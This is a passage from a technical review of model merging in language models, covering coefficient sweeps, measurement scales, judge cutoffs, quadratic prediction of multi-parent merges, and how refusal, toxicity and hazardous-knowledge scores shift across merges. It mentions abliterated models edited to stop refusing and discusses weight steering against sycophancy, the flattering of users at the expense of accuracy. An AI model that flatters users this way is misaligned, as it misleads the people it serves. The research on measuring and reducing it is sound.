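The baseline also has error, because A and B are measured scores. If all three scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, D has a standard error of about 2.4 points at α = 0.5, so a deviation must exceed about 4.8 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero. Calculating D for each prompt and then averaging usually narrows the interval, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel. Hardware can also cause small differences. When Jeong and colleagues retested some of their models on different GPUs, the average scores changed by up to 0.34 points.

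### What the controls rule out

A deviation from the straight line can have several causes, and most controls replace one parent to isolate one cause. Norm-matching controls for unequal update sizes. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, the refusal model's updates were four to five times as large as the classifier's in every layer. If B's update is four times as large as A's, B contributes four times as much at α = 0.5, and the two contribute equally at α = 0.2. One parent can therefore seem to dominate a merge simply because the coefficient doesn't account for update size.

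To correct for this, the researcher rescales B's update in each weight matrix to the length of A's:

b′ = b·‖a‖ / ‖b‖

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* does this for each module before its sweeps. However, the rescaled parent is a different model from the original B and may show B's behaviour more weakly or more strongly, so it needs its own test at α = 1. The sweep should also be run at the original scale, since that is how most people would merge the models. The choice of scale can determine whether there is any behaviour left to measure. In one of the paper's merges at the original scale, a 10% share of the second adapter removed both of the behaviours being studied.

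Replacing B's update with a random one of the same size tests whether B's training matters. If A's behaviour fades just as quickly, the loss doesn't depend on anything B learned. It could come from shrinking A's update or from disturbing the weights. A sweep of W + (1 − α)·a, which shrinks A's update and adds nothing, separates these two explanations.

Random numbers are still a poor imitation of fine-tuning, which produces structured changes and often pushes a model towards ordinary, helpful replies. Replacing B with an unrelated benign parent, such as a maths adapter, controls for these effects. Suppose A gives reckless advice and B gives cautious advice. If a maths adapter removes the recklessness as quickly as B does, the sweep provides no evidence that B's caution removed it. Using several benign adapters is better, since any one of them may have peculiarities.

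If a merge fails to combine two behaviours, the base model may be too small to hold both, or the prompts may be unable to bring them out. A model trained jointly on both parents' data rules out these explanations if it shows both behaviours on the same prompts. But it doesn't show how a mixture should behave, since training on both datasets can produce abilities that neither parent has.

The output mixture is a check on the measurements, because its average over single replies should match the straight-line baseline. If the average for a mixture built from fresh parent replies seems to bend or jump by more than chance would explain, the sampling, scoring or analysis is at fault, and the same problem may also affect the merged models' results.

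### How the scale changes the verdict

Researchers can report the same behaviour as a probability or as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. The earlier example, in which log-odds rise steadily from −4 in parent A to +4 in parent B, looks very different on the two scales:

| α | Log-odds of complying | Probability of complying | Straight line between the parents' probabilities | Effective coefficient from probabilities |
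|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 1 | +4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |

Every merge lies exactly on the line on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale A seems to dominate at 0.25 and B at 0.75. The two scales agree at the midpoint here only because the parents' log-odds are equally far from zero. If the log-odds instead ran from −6 to +2, the midpoint would have a 12% probability of complying, compared with 44% on a straight line between the parents' probabilities, and A would seem to dominate an equal merge.

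The right scale depends on the question. Probabilities are better for estimating how often users will receive a harmful answer, and an output mixture forms a straight line on that scale. Log-odds are closer to what the network computes before the final S-curve, so they are better for testing whether the merge changed that computation in proportion to the coefficient. Researchers who claim dominance should state which scale they used, and the claim is more convincing if it holds on both.

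For a single prompt, a reversal doesn't depend on this choice, because converting log-odds into probabilities preserves their order. But the average probability over several prompts can rise well above both parents and then fall again, even when the log-odds for each prompt change linearly with α. Suppose the log-odds of complying rise linearly from −2 to +6 on one prompt and fall linearly from +6 to −2 on another. Each parent complies 56% of the time on average. At α = 0.5 the log-odds are +2 on both prompts, so the merge complies 88% of the time.

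### When a steep change looks like a jump

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model whose output changed abruptly while an internal measurement barely changed. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni trained small language models to complete ten sentences with one word instead of a near-synonym. To track progress, they borrowed the density matrix from quantum physics and built a score from the models' word probabilities and the similarity between the words' internal vectors.

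In one example, a 360-million-parameter model was learning to prefer "longing" to "yearning". At the ninth training step, the measured logit gap between the words rose by only 0.009, but the score rose by 0.69 and the probability of "longing" went from about 50% to about 95%. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jump came from the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities, and not from a sudden reorganisation inside the model.

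The experiment concerns successive training steps, not merges at neighbouring coefficients. Its explanation is also incomplete, because the S-curve's slope never exceeds 0.25. A change of 0.009 in a word's actual log-odds could therefore move its probability by only about 0.2 percentage points, while going from 50% to 95% requires a log-odds change of about 2.9. The measured gap compares only two words and ignores the lengths of the word vectors, which also affect the model's real logits, as the paper acknowledges. The result is therefore better evidence that an internal measurement can miss a change than that the softmax magnified a tiny one.

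Researchers can easily check whether an apparent jump is a steep slope, because they can test a merge at any coefficient in between. If compliance rises from 10% at α = 0.5 to 90% at 0.6, merges at 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 will show how wide the transition is. A network's token probabilities change continuously with its weights, so with ordinary sampling, any jump will turn out to be a slope if the coefficients are spaced closely enough. At temperature 0, the output can still change abruptly, because a tiny change in probabilities can change which token is most likely.

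### How a judge's cutoff can create a jump

Many behavioural tests ask another model to rate each reply and then count the replies below a cutoff, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a judge rates replies from 0 for misaligned to 100 for aligned, and the average rating falls steadily from 90 in parent A to 10 in parent B. Within each merge, the ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a reply counts as misaligned below 30, the misalignment rate is about 1% at α = 0.6, 21% at 0.7, 79% at 0.8 and 99% at 0.9. With a cutoff of 50, the jump would appear around α = 0.5 instead of 0.75.

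Researchers can check whether a jump in the sweep comes from the scoring cutoff, without generating or judging any more replies, by plotting the average rating and recalculating the rates with several cutoffs. If the jump moves along the sweep whenever the cutoff moves, they should report it as a feature of the scoring. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* did this check for a comparison of how quickly two behaviours faded. Across six combinations of cutoffs, between 19 and 22 of the 28 differences were statistically significant, and none significantly changed direction.

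The same paper excludes incoherent replies before calculating the misalignment rate, as is common in this field. This adds a second cutoff, which can change the rate by changing the denominator. Suppose all 100 of parent A's replies are coherent and 20 are misaligned. If a merge makes 50 of the harmless replies incoherent and changes nothing else, the rate rises from 20% to 40%, even though the number of misaligned replies is the same. Reporting the share of excluded replies at each coefficient would let readers detect this effect.

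A reasoning step before the answer can have a similar effect. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the models' answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same models' answers changed steadily as the share increased. Kaplan varied training data, not merge coefficients, but a coefficient sweep of reasoning models could produce the same false threshold, so it should be run with reasoning on and with it off.

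### A quadratic model for several parents

With three or more parents, a sweep is no longer a line, and testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Jeong and colleagues use a quadratic formula that chemists and food scientists have long used to study mixtures of ingredients. For T parents with non-negative coefficients λ₁ to λ_T that add up to 1, the predicted score is

q(λ) = Σ β_i·λ_i + Σ β_ij·λ_i·λ_j

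where the second sum includes each pair of parents once. The formula needs no squared terms, because coefficients that add up to 1 allow each square to be rewritten using the terms already there.

The values of β follow from tests of the parents and their equal merges. If λ_i = 1 and every other coefficient is zero, the formula reduces to β_i, so β_i must equal parent i's score, M_i. In an equal merge of parents i and j, both coefficients are ½ and their product is ¼. Setting the prediction equal to the measured midpoint score, M_ij, gives

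M_ij = (M_i + M_j) / 2 + β_ij / 4

and therefore

β_ij = 4·M_ij − 2·(M_i + M_j)

The pairwise term is thus four times the midpoint's deviation from the straight line. Two of the Gemma fine-tunes, both trained to follow instructions, averaged 50.1 and 58.5 points across five kinds of test. Their equal merge averaged 65.3 points, so β_ij = 4 × 65.3 − 2 × (50.1 + 58.5) = 44.0. With two parents, the predicted score is the straight-line baseline plus β·α(1 − α), the same shape that the second-order expansion gives for small updates.

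SLIM, the method that Jeong and colleagues built on this formula, needs T(T + 1)/2 tests for T parents. With eight parents, that means 8 tests of single models and 28 of pairs merged in equal parts. For both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they used these 36 results to predict the average scores of 150 unseen merges of all eight parents. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.936 for Gemma and 0.959 for Llama, and the mean errors were 1.93 and 1.07 points out of 100. Since none of the 36 tests involved more than two parents, this is strong evidence that interactions between pairs explain most of the variation in the average.

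Single behaviours were harder to predict. For Gemma's maths scores the rank correlation was −0.24, so the predicted order ran slightly opposite to the actual one. For its refusal rate on harmful requests the correlation was 0.94 but the mean error was 9.2 points, so the predictions ranked the merges well without getting the rates right. Errors in different directions partly cancel in an average, but a study of a single trait doesn't have this benefit. For the Gemma merge that SLIM selected as best, the predicted refusal rate was 11.6 points too high and the predicted instruction-following score 3.0 points too low, while the predicted overall average was only 2.2 points too high.

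The quadratic also can't represent every shape, because its single term for each pair predicts the same deviation from the straight line at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. In the S-curve example above, the midpoint lies on the straight line, so β is zero and the quadratic predicts a straight line throughout. It misses deviations of 14 percentage points in opposite directions at the two quarter points.

The quadratic can also predict reversals that don't exist. The fitted curve stays monotone only if the midpoint's effective coefficient is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose A refuses 90% of requests, B refuses 10% and their equal merge refuses 85%. The pairwise term is then 1.4, and the quadratic predicts a refusal rate of 96% at α = 0.25, above either parent. The true curve might instead stay near 90% and then fall steeply after the midpoint, and only further measurements can distinguish the two.

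Jeong and colleagues checked the quadratic on merges of two parents at one-third and two-thirds, which they hadn't used to fit it. The mean errors were small, at 1.74 points for Gemma and 1.38 for Llama, but the largest were 8.08 and 4.28. A cubic version can represent uneven curves and interactions among three parents, but with eight parents it needs 120 tests. The merges selected with the cubic scored slightly better than the quadratic's on the tests used for selection and slightly worse on held-out tests.

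### Telling a reversal from noise

A score is non-monotone if it changes direction as the coefficient rises, and noise can easily create this pattern. Five measurements with the same true score can be ranked in 120 orders, only two of which rise or fall steadily across the sweep. A flat five-point sweep would therefore show an apparent reversal about 98% of the time. The parents' scores usually differ, but noise can also create false reversals in any flat stretch between them.

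To find out how many replies a test needs, the researcher first chooses the smallest reversal worth detecting. Suppose compliance generally rises with α, and the researcher wants to detect a fall from 50% at α = 0.5 to 40% at α = 0.75. For independent replies, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 385 replies per merge

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Halving the difference to 5 points raises the number of replies needed per merge to about 1,560. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation and can also simulate cases where the same prompts are hard for both models.

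These figures apply to one comparison chosen in advance. Five coefficients give ten possible pairs, and picking the pair with the largest apparent reversal raises the risk of a false alarm. Holm's correction, which *evalci* also provides, tests the most significant of the ten differences against a limit of 0.5% instead of 5%. This raises the requirement in the example to about 650 replies per merge. It takes fewer replies to find a suspicious pair with a small first sweep and then test only that pair with new prompts, for which 385 independent replies are enough.

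Repeated replies to the same prompt provide less information than replies to different prompts. With m replies per prompt, the total number of replies needed increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)·r, where r is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. In the earlier refusal example, r was 0.2 for the output mixture, so with five replies per prompt the factor is 1.8, and 385 independent replies become about 693, or roughly 140 prompts. If a merge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, r is 1 and repetition adds nothing, so the test needs 385 prompts. A sweep may need fewer, because comparing the merges on the same prompts can reduce the noise considerably.

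If the reversal remains, the next step is to look at individual prompts, because prompts that each change steadily, but in opposite directions, can produce a reversal in the average. A fall at 0.75 is also more convincing if merges at 0.7 and 0.8 show it too, although a very narrow dip could still be real.

A sweep that finds no reversal should also report a confidence interval. With 385 independent replies per merge and rates near 50%, a measured difference of zero is still consistent with a true fall of about 7 percentage points. More replies would narrow the interval, but only for the two parents tested. A claim about a kind of merge, rather than one pair of models, requires fine-tuning the parents again with different random seeds and repeating the sweep.

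## When does behaviour stay between the parents, and when does it leave their range?

In published sweeps, writing style mostly stays between the parents, while test accuracy often rises above both. Safety scores follow neither pattern reliably. Coefficients far enough outside the range from 0 to 1 break the model.

### Style between two opposed fine-tunes

In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) tested five attributes of style: sentiment, politeness, formality, simplicity and humour. For each attribute, they trained two LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B, one at each extreme. The simple parent, for example, was trained on very simple stories and the complex parent on chapters of novels. They merged each pair linearly at a range of coefficients and used each merged model to write three continuations of each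 of 1,000 story prompts. A classifier then estimated the probability that a continuation was polite, formal and so on.

All five scores rose smoothly with the coefficient. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose in roughly a straight line, while sentiment and humour flattened near the ends. The classifier converts its logits into probabilities with an S-curve, which produces this kind of flattening, so the text itself may have changed more evenly than the scores.

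Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also compared the merges with models trained on blended data. For example, the counterpart to the merge at α = 0.25 was trained on one part polite text to three parts impolite text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the merges' scores differed from those of the blended-data models by 0.051 on average. The difference was smallest for formality (0.006) and largest for humour (0.105). Two methods that combine the logits of several models instead of merging their weights had average differences of 0.109 and 0.152.

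These results are good evidence for betweenness and, for three of the attributes, for the straight-line baseline, but they don't show what kind of mixture the merges are. A model trained on an equal blend of polite and impolite text should ideally write politely half the time and rudely the other half. An average politeness score of 0.5 is consistent with this model, but equally with one that always writes in a lukewarm tone. A proposed reanalysis would plot the scores of individual continuations, which should cluster at the two extremes for the first model and around the middle for the second.

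### Several attributes at once

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis then averaged merges for different attributes into a single model, with mixing weights that add up to 1. With all five attributes in the model, raising one attribute's coefficient still raised the model's score for that attribute, and the effect grew with the attribute's mixing weight.

To look for side effects, they fixed one attribute at its positive extreme, varied a second from one extreme to the other and recorded how far the first attribute's score moved. The largest average movement across all 20 ordered pairs was 0.038, when they held sentiment fixed and varied humour. They suggest that the side effects are small because the adapters' updates are nearly perpendicular.

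One combination, the merge of the humorous, formal and simple models, left its parents' range. The formal and simple models also scored high on humour, but blends of the three scored lower than the parents. The same happened with formality. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis describe the blend as the most neutral model of the set.

This neutrality may come from the base model. The average of three perpendicular updates of equal length is only 58% as long as each one, so the merged model is closer to the base model than any parent is. Scoring the base model with the same classifiers would show whether the low humour score is a partial return to the base model's style.

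### Accuracy above both parents

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, ran sweeps between pretrained models and their official instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests and behave safely. One parent is the base model, so its task vector is zero and the linear merge reduces to W + α·b, where b is the update from instruction tuning. The sweep therefore scales a single update. They mainly used SLERP, but linear and DARE-TIES merges gave similar results.

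They measured accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N)·|accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. For each model, it lists the SLERP merge with the highest accuracy.

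| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, best merge | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, instruction-tuned | Calibration error, best merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 44.3% (α = 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% (α = 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 37.8% (α = 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
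| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 45.8% (α = 0.7) | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% (α = 0.9) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Picking the best of nine coefficients on the same test used to report the score exaggerates the gain somewhat, but it can't explain the whole effect. For Gemma-3-12B, all seven merges from α = 0.1 to 0.7 were more accurate than either parent, and their scores rose and fell smoothly around the peak. But Llama's best merge only equalled its instruction-tuned parent, and Gemma-3-4B gained less than a point.

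Across the same sweep, the model's confidence changed nearly in proportion to the merge weights, while its accuracy moved outside the parents' range. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B was about 93% confident on MMLU-Pro, the pretrained model at most 45%, and the equal merge about 71%. A straight line between the parents predicts at most about 69% for the equal merge.

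### Why a high score need not mean a new disposition

A test score often depends on several traits, which can change in opposite directions along the sweep. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it knows the answer and follows the required format. The chance of knowing the answer falls steadily from 90% in parent A to 50% in parent B, while the chance of following the format rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If the two are independent, each parent is right 45% of the time. The equal merge has a 70% chance of each, so it is right 49% of the time. It scores higher than both parents even though each trait lies exactly on the straight line between the parents' values.

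Hu and colleagues found that a merged model outperformed both parents on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the distribution of people's answers to surveys and experiments. The pretrained Gemma-3-12B scored 7.7, the instruction-tuned model 18.2 and the best merge 20.4. Predicting well requires understanding the question, which instruction tuning may improve, and spreading probability over several answers, which instruction tuning tends to suppress. A merge with some of each ability could outperform both parents without having any ability they lack.

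Averaging can also cancel errors. If each parent gets a different one of two questions right, a merge that averages their log-odds can get both right, even though its log-odds on each question still fall between the parents'. Similarly, the merge in the earlier two-prompt example complied more often than either parent.

Hu and colleagues favour a geometric explanation, in which instruction tuning leaves the weights in a sharp minimum of the loss and merging moves them back towards a flatter region, but they acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why merges beat both parents. None of these explanations involves a new disposition. To show that a merge has one, a researcher would need to find prompts on which the merge reliably does something that neither parent nor the base model does.

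### When the base model is better than the parents

The base model matters even more in merges of many fine-tunes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected 12 public fine-tunes of each of four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The collections were deliberately varied, and one included a maths specialist, a safety fine-tune and a model for evaluating offers from the TV show *Shark Tank*. Hitit and colleagues used six methods to merge random subsets of 2 to 10 fine-tunes, as well as all 12, and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

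Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes were more accurate than their base models, and the fine-tunes as a whole were 1.1 percentage points worse on average. With task arithmetic, merges of two fine-tunes beat the base about half the time, and every merge of six or more beat it. Merges of all 12 gained 1.0 point over the base on average. For three of the four base models, the merge of all 12 also beat the best individual fine-tune. For the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, one fine-tune was unusually strong, and the full merge scored 0.6 points below it.

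Some of the merged model's advantage over its best parent comes from the base model. For Qwen3-4B, the best fine-tune averaged 54.5%, while the unmodified base model averaged 55.3%. The merge of all 12 fine-tunes beat the best one by 1.7 points but the base model by only 0.9, so comparing the merge only with its parents would make the gain from merging look about twice as large as it was.

Methods designed to reduce interference between updates did no better. TIES merges of all 12 fine-tunes gained 0.1 points on average and stayed close to the base. Iso-C, which gives every main direction in the combined update equal strength, moved the weights much farther and lost 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues attribute this drop to the weights leaving the region around the base where the loss stays low. They suggest that task arithmetic works better because it effectively averages the updates and so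 stays near the base.

Hitit and colleagues measured only benchmark accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about dispositions. Their collections would suit a study of dispositions, though, because each contained at least one "abliterated" model, edited to stop it refusing requests. A proposed follow-up would measure refusals in the same merges, starting with the Llama-3.2-3B collection, which also contains a safety fine-tune.

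### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Hu and colleagues tested safety along the sweep from pretrained to instruction-tuned weights. They used ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Higher WMDP scores are more worrying.

| α | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
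|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

On ToxiGen, merges with 90% of the instruction-tuning update were far less safe than linear interpolation between the parents would predict. For Gemma, interpolation gives a score of 82.1 at α = 0.9, about 24 points above the actual score. Two-thirds of Gemma's improvement and all of Qwen's came between α = 0.9 and α = 1. Every Qwen merge scored below the pretrained model, by up to 2.5 points.

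Such a late change could have at least two causes. The score may change steeply between 0.9 and 1, perhaps because the test counts only which of several answers is most likely. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at four successive coefficients, which suggests that the test was insensitive there, as it would be if the model kept giving the same default answer. Alternatively, the endpoint may have been processed differently, since it was the official release and the merges came from merging software. Testing merges made with the same software at 0.95 and at exactly 1 would distinguish these explanations.

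On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges scored above both parents, by as much as 2.4 points, and Qwen's highest score was 1.7 points above its pretrained parent. Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and neighbouring merges are too similar to count as independent evidence. The rise is still plausible, because WMDP asks multiple-choice questions much like those of MMLU-Pro, so whatever improves a merge's score on one should help on the other. A merge can answer somewhat more questions about dangerous subjects correctly without being any more likely to comply with harmful requests, which WMDP doesn't measure.

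Hu and colleagues conclude that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their own scores show small exceptions for Qwen on ToxiGen and for both models on WMDP. The practical argument is also incomplete, because people who deploy a merge will usually be replacing the instruction-tuned model, and the loss on ToxiGen relative to that model is large.

### Instruction-following and a doubtful reversal

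The same study includes IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. At the midpoint, Gemma-3-12B scored 47.5%, close to the linear prediction of 48.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose late in the sweep. Its parents scored 7.8% and 73.0%, but the merge at α = 0.9 reached only 39.2%, for an effective coefficient of 0.48. Unequal update sizes, which can make one parent dominate in other merges, can't explain this late rise because the sweep contains only one update.

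As α rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the linear merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.3%, 27.0%, 50.1% and 32.7% on IFEval, while the SLERP merges scored 40.7%, 44.9%, 51.4% and 53.4%. For close fine-tunes, SLERP and linear merging produce almost the same weights, and the two series never differed by more than about 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. The two dips in the linear scores are therefore more likely to come from a fault in generating or scoring the replies than from a real change in behaviour. Running the linear merges again would be an easy way to check.

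### Beyond the endpoints

At α = 2, the linear formula gives W − a + 2·b, which subtracts parent A's update and doubles parent B's. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that style scores for many attributes kept changing predictably as α rose to about 2 or fell to about −1. Beyond those limits, the scores became erratic, perplexity rose sharply and the text became less varied.

Instruction tuning tolerated much less extrapolation. Hu and colleagues applied more than 100% of the update to the pretrained Gemma-3-12B and measured how often the result succeeded on several tests, including the hardest problems in the MATH collection:

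| α | IFEval | MATH, hardest problems | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 39.8% |
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.6% | 11.6% |

At α = 2, the model scored close to chance on MMLU-Pro, and its calibration had worsened further. Hu and colleagues conclude that amplifying task vectors isn't a viable way to improve a model.

That conclusion is too general. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) reports that moving past an aligned model, along the line from an earlier checkpoint, can improve it. The earlier checkpoint had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and the aligned model was the same model after training on people's preferences between replies. Extrapolating from a model that had completed only 20% of its preference training produced one that outperformed the fully trained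 model. The method also raised the scores of existing open models, with 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks of reply quality.

The size of the update could explain why the two findings differ. Preference training typically changes the weights only slightly, and the extrapolation method relies on a first-order approximation that holds for small changes. The update in the Gemma experiment was the whole difference between the pretrained and the finished model. The second-order error grows with the square of the update's size, so a coefficient of 1.5 can ruin a model when the update is large, even if it is harmless when the update is small. The choice of measure may also matter, since an amplified model could write replies that judges prefer while becoming less accurate at maths.

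### Adding the difference between two opposed fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering puts this kind of extrapolation to deliberate use. Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (November 2025), fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show its opposite. They then add a multiple of the difference between the two task vectors to the model they want to change:

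M = W + k·(a − b)

Subtraction cancels whatever the two fine-tunes learned in common, such as the format and subject matter of their training examples. The relation to an ordinary sweep becomes clear after rewriting the linear merge as

M(α) = W + ½·(a + b) + (½ − α)·(a − b)

The sweep and steering both move the weights along a − b, but the sweep keeps the shared part, ½·(a + b), at every coefficient, while steering leaves it out. A steered model therefore doesn't usually lie on the line between the two fine-tunes, so its behaviour is evidence about the direction between them, not about whether their merges are mixtures.

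Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Weight steering often carried over better to situations unlike the training examples before it damaged general ability. It also reduced sycophancy that models had acquired while learning a particular task and preserved their gains on that task. (Other researchers have scaled personality traits with similar arithmetic.)

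The method only partly repaired the model after task training, and a large enough k degrades the model's general capabilities. The direction also depends on what the opposite fine-tune learned. If its examples mostly show a model contradicting users, subtracting sycophancy might make the model contradict users who are right. A test of the steered model should therefore include correct users as well as mistaken ones.

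### Damage that an average can hide

A merge can also leave its parents' range by producing broken text in some replies. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) examined merges meant to align models with human preferences. They used 16 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested both interpolation and extrapolation with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. They found that merging could cause localized degeneration even when overall performance appeared to improve.

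A merge's average score can rise even when some of its replies collapse. Suppose a judge gives a parent's replies an average of 7 out of 10. In the merge, 97% of replies improve to an average of 7.4, and the other 3% collapse into repetition and score 1. The merge's average is 7.2, so it looks like an improvement despite the useless replies. The same problem could affect the benchmark gains reported for extrapolated models, because those are also averages.

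Broken replies can distort a sweep of style as well, because a classifier may assign an arbitrary style to a reply that repeats one phrase. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis checked variety in their style merges and found it as high as in the models trained on blended data, but they also averaged this measure over all the text. Reading some of the worst replies from each merge and both parents would reveal failures that don't show up in the average.

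## Why does one parent's behaviour sometimes take over?

A merged model can stay within its parents' range and still score almost the same as one of them. For example, Choudhary and colleagues found that equal merges of two safety models kept most of one parent's refusals but lost nearly all of the other's ability to grade harm.

### A refusal model merged with a harm classifier

Both parents were full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with a billion parameters. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, using the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training, using 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. Choudhary and colleagues trained both with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, then merged them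 with four methods at α = 0.5.

| Model | Grading accuracy | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Straight-line baseline | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
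| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The linear merge behaved more like the refusal parent than an even mixture would. It scored 12.7% on grading, compared with a straight-line baseline of (77.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 38.9%, and refused 81.1% of the adversarial prompts, compared with a baseline of (0.8 + 88.0) / 2 = 44.4%. With the refusal model as parent B, the effective coefficient was 0.84 for grading, 0.92 for refusal and 0.73 for harmless prompts, instead of 0.5. Retention was 16% for grading and 88% for refusal. The TIES and DARE-TIES merges came close to the refusal parent on all three scores.

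Some of this imbalance depends on the scale. Averaging the parents' log-odds and converting the result back into a percentage gives 14% for grading, close to the 12.7% that the merge scored. The same calculation gives 20% for refusal, a long way from 81.1%. Refusal therefore dominates on both scales, whereas the loss of grading is a large departure from the line only in percentages. (The log-odds of an average over many prompts are only a rough substitute for the log-odds on each prompt.)

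The grading score may also combine two kinds of failure, misjudging harm and not giving a grade. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time if the four levels were equally common, so the base model, at 0.3%, was probably not giving valid grades at all. A merge that refuses a medical prompt would also get no credit, even if it could have graded the prompt correctly. Scoring only the replies that contain a grade would help show whether a merge has lost the ability to judge harm or has just stopped giving grades.

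### How each method treats a larger update

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the takeover to the size of the updates (task vectors). The two updates have a cosine of 0.011, so they are almost perpendicular and barely cancel each other. But the refusal update has a length of 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading update. The refusal model was trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grading model, which probably explains much of the difference in length.

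Linear merging halves both updates, so the refusal update remains four to five times as long as the grading update. SLERP gave nearly the same results because it reduced to linear merging in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues used mergekit, a standard merging program that treats weights as parallel when their cosine is above 0.9995, and every layer passed that threshold.

TIES can favour the larger update more strongly, because it chooses one sign for each weight. When the signs conflicted, it chose the refusal model's sign 73.5% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues argue that trimming also favours the refusal model, but the original version of TIES trims each task vector separately and keeps the same fraction of each.

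Sign conflicts lost by the grading model also seem insufficient to explain why the merged model stopped grading correctly. Two unrelated updates should have opposite signs at about half of the weights. Before any trimming, the refusal model would then override about 37% of the grading model's changes, mostly the smaller ones. Most of the grading update would survive, yet accuracy fell to 0.6%. Applying the trimming step to the grading model alone would show whether trimming caused the drop.

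In DARE-TIES, the random deletions preserve the ratio between the two updates on average, but the sign election that follows again favours the larger update. This merge refused 85.3% of adversarial prompts, the highest rate of the four merges.

### Does size explain the takeover?

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, offer a geometric argument for dominance by size. Suppose two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer. Their sum then has these cosines with the two vectors:

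cosine with the longer = 1 / √(1 + δ²)

cosine with the shorter = δ / √(1 + δ²)

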